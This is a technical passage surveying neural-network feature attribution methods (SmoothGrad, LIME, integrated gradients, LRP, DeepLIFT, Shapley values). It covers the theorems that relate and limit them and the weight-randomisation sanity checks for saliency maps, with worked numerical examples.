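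SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same score for the cubic $f(a)=a^3$ at $x=1$ with $\sigma=0.5$. SmoothGrad averages the gradient $3a^2$ and gets $3(1+0.25)=3.75$, while the plain gradient at $x=1$ is 3. C-LIME divides the covariance of $a^3$ and $\epsilon$ by $\sigma^2$, where $a=1+\epsilon$. Since $a^3=1+3\epsilon+3\epsilon^2+\epsilon^3$, the covariance is $3\sigma^2+3\sigma^4=0.9375$, and dividing by $\sigma^2=0.25$ gives 3.75.

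Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but the proof uses integration by parts, which fails when the output jumps. A decision tree's output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and SmoothGrad gives every part of the input a score of zero. C-LIME gives nonzero scores because the outputs on either side of a jump differ. The theorem holds for ReLU networks because their outputs have kinks but no jumps.

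### LIME as people use it

Unlike ordinary LIME, C-LIME weights all copies equally and has no penalty for using many parts. It also doesn't sort continuous values into bins before fitting, as LIME's default implementation does, or switch parts on and off, as LIME usually does for pictures and text. The cubic at $x=1$ shows how much some of these choices matter.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3 |
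| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.5$ | 3.75 |
| C-LIME, $\sigma=0.5$ | 3.75 |
| C-LIME with a penalty of $0.25\,w^2$ | 1.88 |
| C-LIME without the intercept $b$ | 2.15 |
| LIME with an on/off mask and baseline 0 | 1 |

The mask makes the biggest difference. When the input has only one part, masking produces just two distinct copies, the original and the baseline, and the line through them has slope $f(1)-f(0)=1$. This slope is a global score in the sense of Ancona and colleagues, while SmoothGrad gives a local one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a LIME heatmap made with grey patches to match a SmoothGrad map of the same photograph.

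The penalty distorts the scores less. Agarwal and colleagues show that a squared penalty with strength $\lambda$ changes the formula to $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))$. If the noise is independent across parts and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each, this multiplies every score by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ and doesn't change the ranking. Weighting nearby copies more heavily is also harmless if the weights follow a bell curve. A normal density times a bell curve is a narrower normal density, so the result is SmoothGrad with a smaller noise variance.

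Even when the two methods agree, they describe the model only over the neighbourhood that the noise covers. For the cubic, the score is $3(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 3.03 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 6 at $\sigma=1$. Each score is the slope of the best line for its own neighbourhood and a poor guide to other neighbourhoods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat attribution methods more generally as approximations of a model near an input. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), Han and colleagues show that perturbation-based attributions always fail to match the model in some neighbourhood.

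### How many noisy copies the agreement needs

The theorem concerns expected scores, but in practice scores are computed from a limited number of copies. Agarwal and colleagues show that for SmoothGrad, a number of copies that grows with $(G/\varepsilon)^2\ln(d/\delta)$ is enough, where $G$ is the greatest length of the gradient vector, $\varepsilon$ the allowed error, $d$ the number of parts and $\delta$ the allowed probability of a larger error. This bound grows only logarithmically with $d$, while their bound for C-LIME grows with $d\ln d$, because each copy supplies one output instead of $d$ derivatives. A linear fit with $d$ weights and an intercept has no unique solution with fewer than $d+1$ copies, so scoring every pixel of a 100 by 100 image would take at least 10,001 copies.

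The C-LIME bound also contains the length of $x$, even though shifting the model and the input together should not change a fitted slope. The length enters because the proof uses the least-squares formula without an intercept on samples centred at $x$ rather than zero. This generally gives a different slope from the fit in the theorem (2.15 against 3.75 for the cubic), so the bound does not strictly apply to the scores that match SmoothGrad.

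Agarwal and colleagues also measured the agreement on small networks with ten neurons per hidden layer. They used simulated data with two features, financial records of about 10,500 Polish companies with 15 features, and about 12,300 online shopping sessions with 11 features. The average distance between the two sets of scores shrank as the number of copies grew, and about 100 copies were enough for near agreement, far fewer than the bounds require. The scores converged more slowly for a less accurate network (86 per cent accuracy against 96). These results are encouraging for tables with a dozen columns but provide little evidence about images.

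### Stability and the loss of local detail

Averaging over noise also limits how fast the scores can change when the input moves. Agarwal and colleagues state that, for both SmoothGrad and C-LIME, the distance between the scores at two inputs is at most $G/(2\sigma)$ times the distance between the inputs. This constant is too small. For $f(a)=G|a|$, whose gradient is $G$ to the right of zero and $-G$ to the left, the SmoothGrad score at zero changes at a rate of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,G/\sigma$, about $0.8\,G/\sigma$. The error comes from a lemma that equates the total variation distance between two densities with the integral of their absolute difference, when it is half that integral. Correcting the lemma doubles the constant to $G/\sigma$.

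SmoothGrad can still be less sensitive than integrated gradients to a small change in the input. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the integrated gradients score of $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0 as the input moves from (1, 1.1) to (1, 0.9). The SmoothGrad score of $x_1$ with $\sigma=0.5$ is the probability that its noisy value is the smaller of the two, which falls only from 0.56 to 0.44.

The same averaging makes a score less specific to the input. In their experiments on agreement and stability, Agarwal and colleagues scaled real-world features to variance 1 and added noise with variance 1, so the noisy copies were as spread out as the whole dataset. They then compared each input with ten neighbours drawn with variance 0.01, and the largest difference in scores approached zero as the number of copies grew. The neighbourhoods overlapped so much that this was almost bound to happen. A small $\sigma$ is better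 for users who want to know what is special about one input, but it makes the scores less stable.

### Modified gradients

Other methods coincide because they multiply the input by something close to a gradient. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) credits earlier work with describing gradient × input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT this way.

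Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. At each neuron, it divides the neuron's share of the output among the neurons below in proportion to what each contributed to the weighted sum $z$. If $g(z)$ is the neuron's output, this is equivalent to computing a gradient with the ratio $g(z)/z$ in place of the slope $g'(z)$. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so LRP equals gradient × input on ReLU networks without biases. Sarpong and Commey give this condition for the common ε variant, which uses a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. For other neurons, the ratio and the slope can differ a lot. At $z=2$, the S-shaped function tanh has a slope of 0.07 but a ratio of 0.48, so LRP still gives sizeable scores to the inputs of a saturated neuron.

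Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT compares each neuron's state with its state at the baseline. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of the activation function $g$ with $\frac{g(z)-g(z')}{z-z'}$, where $z$ and $z'$ are the neuron's weighted sums at the input and the baseline. For example, the network $1-\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$ caps the sum of the input's two parts at 1. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the neuron's weighted sum goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the replacement slope is ½ and each part scores 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients for small input increments, where this ratio approaches the ordinary derivative.

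With a single large step from the baseline, the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of networks:

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$

The two networks have the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the left network and (2, −1) for the right one. So part of a DeepLIFT score can reflect how the network is built rather than what it computes.

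### Fourteen methods in one formula

The framework of Deng and colleagues, which expands the model around the baseline, covers both gradient and perturbation methods. Each score is a weighted sum

$$\phi_i=\sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j)+\sum_S w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

where $\psi(j)$ is the independent effect of part $j$, and $J(S)$ adds up all the terms that involve exactly the parts in the set $S$. The weights $w$ are what distinguish one method from another. In their example of a face recogniser, one term multiplies an eye, a nose and a mouth, and resetting any of the three to its baseline removes the whole term.

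They also prove that $J(S)$ equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that measures what a group achieves beyond what its subgroups achieve. For two parts, the dividend is the same combination of four outputs that determines how much patch size matters in occlusion, so four runs of the model are enough to measure an interaction defined through derivatives.

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should give each part its full independent effect, divide each interaction only among the parts involved, and divide all of it. Occlusion breaks the last condition. In their study-room classifier, with all the objects present, it scores the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, for a total of 9, although the output is 5. Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule satisfy all three conditions, but integrated gradients and Shapley values can still divide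 the same interaction differently.

What counts as an interaction also depends on the point around which one expands the function. The 2021 framework expands around the input instead of the baseline. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), this gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ independent contributions of 6 each and an interaction of −6. Expanding around the baseline gives independent contributions of zero and an interaction of 6. Both sets add up to the output of 6. A claim that a method ignores interactions therefore needs to specify the expansion point.

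In ReLU networks, derivatives at the baseline can also miss interactions. Near a baseline of (0, 0), the capped sum equals $x_1+x_2$, so its derivatives there give two independent effects of 1 and no interaction. These effects add up to 2 at (1, 1), but the output there is 1. Deng and colleagues use softplus networks to reason about such cases. The Harsanyi dividend needs no derivatives and correctly gives −1 for the pair.

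### Gradient × input plus a remainder

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, start from conditions instead of methods. They assume that the scores satisfy completeness, that a part with no influence on the output scores zero (they call this sensitivity), and that the scores of a sum of two models are the sums of their scores (linearity). They show that any such method has the form

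$$\phi(x,f)=\nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-x')+\phi(x,R_{x_0})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies part by part and $R_{x_0}$ is what remains of $f$ after subtracting its linear approximation at $x_0$. The proof is short. The linear approximation is a constant plus one term for each part. Completeness and sensitivity leave only one way to score a function of a single part, which is to give that part the whole change from the baseline. Linearity then allows the scores to be added up.

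They conclude that all such methods are perturbed versions of gradient × input. That seems too strong, because the formula holds for every choice of $x_0$. For the product at (2, 3), integrated gradients gives (3, 3). This equals (6, 6) plus a remainder of (−3, −3) when $x_0$ is the input, (0, 0) plus (3, 3) when $x_0$ is the baseline, and (3, 3) with no remainder when $x_0$ is halfway between them. Only the first case uses gradient × input in the usual sense, and its remainder is half as large as the term it corrects.

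Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the length of the remainder by $L_x\,d\,M/2$ for inputs between 0 and 1. Here $M$ measures how strongly the model curves anywhere in that range, and $L_x$ limits how much the scores can change when the model's output changes slightly. The bound requires a finite $L_x$, which integrated gradients lacks when the input has two or more parts. For example, adding the ripple $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,(x_1-x_2))$ to a model changes no output by more than 0.001, but at (1, 1) with a zero baseline it raises the integrated gradients score of $x_1$ by 10 and lowers that of $x_2$ by 10.

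Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy the condition, since they combine a finite number of outputs, and the ripple changes them by at most 0.001. But $L_x$ is then at least 2, so for an image of 10,000 pixels the bound is at least 10,000 times $M$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing them slightly. But as the smoothing shrinks, the slope changes by the same amount over a shorter distance, so $M$ grows without limit. They also suggest that known faults of gradient × input, such as its resemblance to edge detection, may carry over to every method that satisfies the conditions, but the bound is too loose to establish this.

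Their own proposal keeps linearity and drops the other conditions. They choose scores for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then build up the scores for other models by addition. With two parts, one natural choice gives $x_1$ the score $\int_0^1 f(x_1,y)\,dy$, which is the average output over all values of the other part with $x_1$ held fixed. For the product, this score is $x_1/2$ whatever $x_2$ is. Such a score depends on the part and the model but not on the context, so it is a poor choice for finding out what a word does in a particular sentence.

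### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues test attribution scores against questions that users have. A loan applicant may want to know whether raising a credit score would improve the chance of approval. A doctor may want to know whether small changes to a watermark on an X-ray would alter a diagnosis. Both concern how the model behaves when one part $x_j$ of the input changes by up to $\delta$ and everything else stays the same.

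They treat the user as a statistician choosing between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with $x_j$ or that it falls. The user sees only the scores and applies some rule to them to decide. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is calculated for the worst model consistent with the hypothesis that is true. Under any rule that ignores the scores, specificity and sensitivity add up to 1. For example, a coin flip gives 0.5 for both, while always rejecting the first hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

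The main theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear scores, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can get a total above 1. Linearity here means only that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its parts, each part's score depends only on its own function. The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the range of small changes around $x_j$, as a black image or a training set normally does. It also assumes that the model comes from a class rich enough to show either kind of behaviour near $x_j$ and follow straight lines elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

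The proof constructs two models that receive the same scores. Suppose the input is $x_j=1$, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about changes of up to 0.2. Both models depend only on $x_j$, and straight lines connect the outputs in the table.

| | Output at 0 | at 0.8 | at 1 | at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | −5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Falling model | −5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Both models' outputs are 5 higher at the input than at the baseline, so every complete and linear method gives $x_j$ a score of 5 and all other parts zero. Any rule based only on these scores must therefore treat the two models alike. If it rejects the first hypothesis with probability $t$, its specificity is at most $1-t$ and its sensitivity at most $t$. Changing the output at 0 can give the two models any other shared score, including zero.

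A score of 5 still correctly describes how much the output falls when $x_j$ is reset to its baseline. The theorem is about using such a score to answer a question about small changes. It strengthens Srinivas and Fleuret's finding that a single set of scores cannot be both local and global, because it shows that complete and linear scores may carry no usable information about the slopes near the input.

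One of their examples is a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. If a criterion is either on or off, it has no nearby values, so the theorem does not apply as stated. The inference is still unsafe, because in Janizek and colleagues' network with two switches, each switch has a Shapley value of zero when both are on, yet turning either off changes the output.

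### Which assumptions escape the result

If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility result still holds when the model's slope is limited, because the proof also works with piecewise linear functions of limited slope. They conclude that users would need stronger assumptions about the data or the training process.

They also prove that the plain gradient succeeds for small enough changes. But how small depends on the model, since a network can bend arbitrarily close to the input. For a fixed $\delta$, one can build a model that is flat at the input and rises steeply just beyond it. Its gradient at the input is zero, the same as for a model whose output never changes. So for changes of a given size, the gradient's advantage depends on how smooth the model is.

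To estimate how often the scores mislead, which a worst-case theorem does not show, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the simple models $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope in 25 to 50 per cent of them. The proof assumes that the baselines have mean zero, which the proposition does not state, and that the average of $x^n$ over them is between ½ and 1. The error rate evidently depends heavily on the baseline. With $n=2$ and a single baseline at zero, the signs differ in about 15 per cent of the models, but with a single baseline at 0.8 they differ in only about 2 per cent.

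Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), with ten trained networks for each dataset and 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output varied unusually strongly. Judging either from SHAP or integrated gradients was close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing.

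The results on tabular data support the theorem, because the local methods succeeded on the same networks where the complete ones failed. The image results are harder to interpret. The gradient failed there too, so completeness cannot be the whole explanation, and Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that the tabular networks were closer to linear. They tested ten sampled pixels per image, and one pixel rarely matters much alone. They also approximated integrated gradients with only 20 steps and estimated SHAP on images by masking groups of pixels, so some of the error may be numerical.

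Stable scores do not solve the problem either. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that continuous attribution methods can fail to give the right advice near a model's decision boundary, where the best direction of change switches. This limits how much SmoothGrad's stability helps the loan applicant.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether a part matters within a distance $\delta$, draw random values from that range and see whether the output changes. If the model's slope never exceeds $L$ and the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, it must also change at nearby values. They put the probability of detecting this with $n$ runs at

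$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and a part that has no effect never causes a false alarm. For a slope of at most 1, a change of 5 per cent in the part and a change of 1 per cent in the output, five runs give a probability of 92 per cent.

This is a form of occlusion that tries many replacement values close to the original. Like occlusion in general, it works poorly when parts of the input can substitute for one another. Testing ten pixels of a watermark separately takes about 50 runs but can miss an effect that appears only when several of them change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting such an effect requires about 20,000 runs in which the pixels are tested jointly, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

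## Tests that change the model and keep the input

The formulas limit what a score can respond to, but we can't tell from them how it behaves on a trained network with millions of weights. We can check this directly by keeping the input, changing the model and recomputing the scores. The scores should change if the new model treats the input differently, and stay the same otherwise.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

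The best-known check of this kind is the weight randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It computes an attribution map for an image using a trained network, replaces trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so the two maps must differ if the scores are to be useful for debugging the model.

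*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomised the weights of trained networks in two ways. The cascading version starts at the output layer and moves towards the input until no trained weights remain. The single-layer version randomises one layer and keeps the rest trained. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs and was randomised in 17 steps, and small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

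The tests covered the input gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and three methods from computer vision. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. GradCAM weights each coarse feature map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

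They compared maps using the rank correlation of the signed scores, the rank correlation of the absolute scores, the structural similarity measure SSIM, and a measure of how similar the edge directions are. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise, and all four were close to zero.

Adebayo and colleagues count the input gradient and GradCAM as passing because both changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to two networks, using a skeletal X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages. One network was trained on such X-rays and the other had entirely random weights, but the two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

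The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. After several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, the outline of a bird was still visible and the absolute scores remained correlated with the originals, but the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The measure matters for GradCAM too. Its SSIM values on Inception v3 were close to those of the two guided methods, so it would have failed with them if judged by SSIM alone.

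A second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it fits more than 95 per cent of them. The network has memorised arbitrary labels, so it can only guess on new images. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM produced clearly different maps for this network than for one trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of a digit. In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, many scores changed sign but the digit stayed recognisable. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

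Nearly all these methods use gradients. Occlusion and Shapley values are less likely to fail the test because they consist of differences between model outputs, so they must change when those differences do.

### Why an untrained network gives a convincing map

The output of an edge detector can pass for an explanation because it outlines the objects in an image, and the correct label usually names one of them. Adebayo and colleagues show how a gradient can resemble that output. Their example network applies one small filter at every position, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter and on which nearby ReLUs are active.

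Suppose a long row of pixels has the value 1 on the left and 5 on the right, and each unit computes a weighted sum of a pixel and its left neighbour. The table gives the gradients around the border for two arbitrary filters.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient, filter "pixel − 2 × neighbour" | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, filter "2 × neighbour − pixel" | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

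Both filters single out the border, although neither was trained. Within a uniform area, every unit is in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Units switch state only at the border. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that something similar happens in stacked convolutional layers.

Multiplying by the input adds a second source of structure. In a picture of a digit most pixels are zero, so gradient × input is zero there for every model. If a fifth of the pixels have the value 1 and two models have gradients that are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the absolute scores of the two models still have a correlation of 0.58. The signed scores have a correlation of zero. Integrated gradients behaves similarly on a linear model $w\cdot x$, where the scores are $(x-x')\odot w$ and random weights give a noisy copy of the input. (Adebayo and colleagues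 give half this value, but the gradient is $w$ along the whole path, so the factor of ½ is a slip.)

Guided backpropagation comes closer still to copying the input. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues (2018), which found that under certain conditions the method partly recovers the input and is indifferent to random weights. A network with one hidden layer is enough to see why. Let

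$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\,\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x)$$

with independent normal weights that have mean zero. The plain gradient adds up $v_jw_j$ over the units that are on. Since $v_j$ is negative as often as positive, the terms cancel on average and the map is noise. Guided backpropagation drops every unit with a negative $v_j$, so nothing cancels. A unit is on only if $w_j\cdot x>0$, which means that its weights lean towards the input. If $s$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of $v_j$ and of the entries of $w_j$, the average map is

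$$\frac{N s\sigma}{2\pi}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

This is the input multiplied by a constant. The random deviations from it become relatively smaller as the number of units grows, so a wide untrained network produces a clean picture of its input.

### Objections to the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, soon replied to the method's mixed result. They showed that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if one compares signed scores, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). This agrees with the original measurements, in which the scores did respond to the weights and the failure came from displays that discard the sign. The failure is still a practical problem for people who look at such displays.

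Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in these tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one both respond to it, and correct maps for the two can look alike. They call this confounding, because the task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the test uses. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

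They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of what a random one responds to. In one set of pictures, a digit appeared with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Another task paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of five classes. A network learned this task with about 77 per cent accuracy. In the examples shown, maps from both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks but covered both objects for random ones.

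Guided backpropagation can respond to training, so the claim that it never does was too strong. But the new evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, the practice Adebayo and colleagues set out to replace. It also does not refute the X-ray example, in which a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the methods in use.

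Binder and colleagues accept that scores should depend on the weights but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Noise makes a method look more sensitive than it is. Suppose each map is a signal plus independent noise with $r$ times the signal's variance, and the signals before and after randomisation have correlation $\rho$. The maps then have correlation

$$\frac{\rho}{1+r}$$

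If $\rho=0.8$, a method without noise scores 0.8 and one with $r=3$ scores 0.2, although both contain the same signal. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for SSIM, showing that random, uncorrelated scores can bring its expected value close to zero. Low similarity is a good result in this test, so the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues already implied that pure noise does as well as any method can. The gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which gives them an advantage.

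The other argument is that randomising a network's upper layers leaves its lower layers intact. If the lower layers discard the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can recover it, so the lake's pixels should score low both before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and randomised the rest five times. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the lake and the grass stayed irrelevant each time, and the outline of a fish stayed relevant.

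Strong activations also tend to remain influential when a network's weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues prove a theorem about a single neuron with random weights that receives two equally large groups of inputs, one at least five times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most 6 per cent. An attribution map that changed completely would therefore misrepresent the randomised network.

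Some architectures preserve even more because they have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer and add them to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with their old values. The map barely changed, as it should when the output barely changes. Transformers have skip connections in every block. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) writes the standard vision transformer block as its input plus the output of an attention layer, followed by a second addition of the same kind. Randomising a single block therefore leaves an unrandomised path around it, so similar maps would be weak evidence against a method.

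The rankings also conflict with those from another kind of test. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did badly under randomisation, but Binder and colleagues found them clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients at locating regions where blurring reduces the model's output. This favours guided backpropagation, but perhaps only slightly, because blurring alters a picture most at its edges and an edge detector might also have done well.

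### Attempts at repair

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test. The first reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomises layers from the bottom up. Similarity rose most for gradient-based methods, as expected from the noise argument, and hardly at all for guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise is part of the explanation, but apparently a small part.

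The second version drops similarity altogether. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much less orderly the map becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after, and $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$ of a histogram. This ranking puts guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. But no method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset, and random scores sometimes ranked above SmoothGrad, GradCAM or a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation.

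A more basic problem with using a histogram is that it ignores position. If the highlighted region moved from a dog to a cat and the scores kept the same range, the entropy $\xi$ would not change, so the test would miss a move that the original comparison would at least detect.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests' reliability by checking whether their results hold up under minor disturbances and change under major ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the sixteen ratings average 0.65 for the entropy version, 0.62 for the averaged version and 0.61 for the original. The improvements are modest, and some are within the margin of error.

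The two groups reach similar conclusions. Binder and colleagues recommend the test only to check whether randomisation affects the scores at all. Hedström and colleagues report that all ten methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, pass by that standard. This seems to contradict the 2018 result, but the standard is lower because any change in the scores counts as a pass.

### What a pass and a failure prove

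Passing one of these tests proves that the weights affect the scores, but not that the scores are right, because random numbers seeded with the weights would also pass. Integrated gradients passes with signed scores, yet the impossibility theorems show that it cannot reliably answer questions about small changes.

A failure can prove more, but only if randomisation has changed the behaviour that the map should explain. If a network could tell dogs from cats before randomisation but not afterwards, and the map is identical, then the map contains no information about how the network told them apart. Even when the method is not at fault, an object that fills the picture, lower layers that were not randomised, a skip connection, or a display of absolute values can produce a similar map. A tester should rule these out before discarding a method, and in particular should check how much the outputs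 changed.

Training two networks to use different parts of the same picture is a better design than randomisation, because the experimenter knows which scores should change and in what direction. The digit and rectangle tasks do this, and they are similar to tests on images with a known relevant region. However, the networks and pictures are artificial, so an attribution method that succeeds on them may not succeed on a classifier for ordinary photographs.

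### Changing only the target class

A gentler test keeps all the weights and changes the class that the attribution scores explain. The last layer of a classifier computes every logit, the class score before conversion to a probability, as a weighted sum of the same features. Switching the target from cat to dog therefore uses a different set of these weights but leaves the earlier layers unchanged. In a photograph of both animals, the high attribution scores should move from the cat to the dog.

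Guided backpropagation is likely to do badly here. In the random network with one hidden layer, each class has its own weights $v_j$, but all are drawn from the same distribution, so the average map is the same for every class. Adebayo and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), who found that some methods based on backpropagation fail to distinguish between the neurons they are supposed to explain.

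Some newer architectures make the scores depend on the class by construction. Jeanneret and colleagues modify the vision transformer so that it processes image patches separately, and only a summary vector collects information from them. The final summary is a sum of contributions from the patches. Applying the classifier's weights for one class to each contribution gives scores that add up to that class's logit. Changing the target class changes the weights applied to every patch, and there is no separate attribution step that could fail to respond. The contributions still depend on context, because the attention layer weights each patch relative to the others.

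Similar maps for two classes are not always a mistake. Suppose a classifier computes its logits from whiskers, floppy ears and fur:

$$f_{\text{cat}}=3\cdot\text{whiskers}+2\cdot\text{fur},\qquad f_{\text{dog}}=3\cdot\text{ears}+2\cdot\text{fur}$$

The gradient for fur is correctly 2 for both classes. Fur would help tell a cat from a car, but not a cat from a dog.

Absolute values can hide a real difference between classes. In a two-class classifier, the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient for one class is the negative of the gradient for the other. The two absolute maps are therefore identical, and a tester who compares them instead of the signed scores will conclude that the method ignores the class.

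### Adding the same function to every logit

The fur term is an instance of a general problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) describe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A classifier converts logits to probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$. A suitable choice of $g$ can therefore give the logit gradient any appearance without changing the predictions.

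In the classifier for cats and dogs, $g$ is twice the fur feature. The next table compares that classifier with one that lacks the fur term. It lists the gradients for whiskers, ears and fur, in that order, at an input where whiskers and ears both equal 1 and the two classes are equally probable.

| Target | With the fur term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | (3, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Log probability of cat | (1.5, −1.5, 0) | (1.5, −1.5, 0) |
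| Cat logit minus dog logit | (3, −3, 0) | (3, −3, 0) |

The two classifiers assign the same probability to every class, but their cat logits are different functions of the input. Attribution scores for the cat logit can therefore differ without violating implementation invariance, which requires identical scores for networks with identical outputs. Such a guarantee is useful to a user only if the output being explained is the behaviour the user cares about.

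Perturbation methods have the same problem when they measure logits. Occlusion scores change by $g(x)$ minus the value of $g$ with the part removed, and integrated gradients and Shapley values each change by the scores they would give to $g$ alone. The transformer of Jeanneret and colleagues also produces maps that explain logits, so adding one vector to the classifier weights of all classes would change every map without changing any probability. Srinivas and Fleuret advise people who evaluate scores by altering pixels to measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of the logit.

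The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine $g$, and it is puzzling that logit gradients of ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier's logits also behave like a model of the images, with $e^{f_i(x)}$ proportional to how common image $x$ is within class $i$. The logit gradient would then point towards more typical members of the class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by varying how closely networks were trained to match the distribution of images. A closer match gave the gradients more structure and explanatory power, and a poorer match gave them less.

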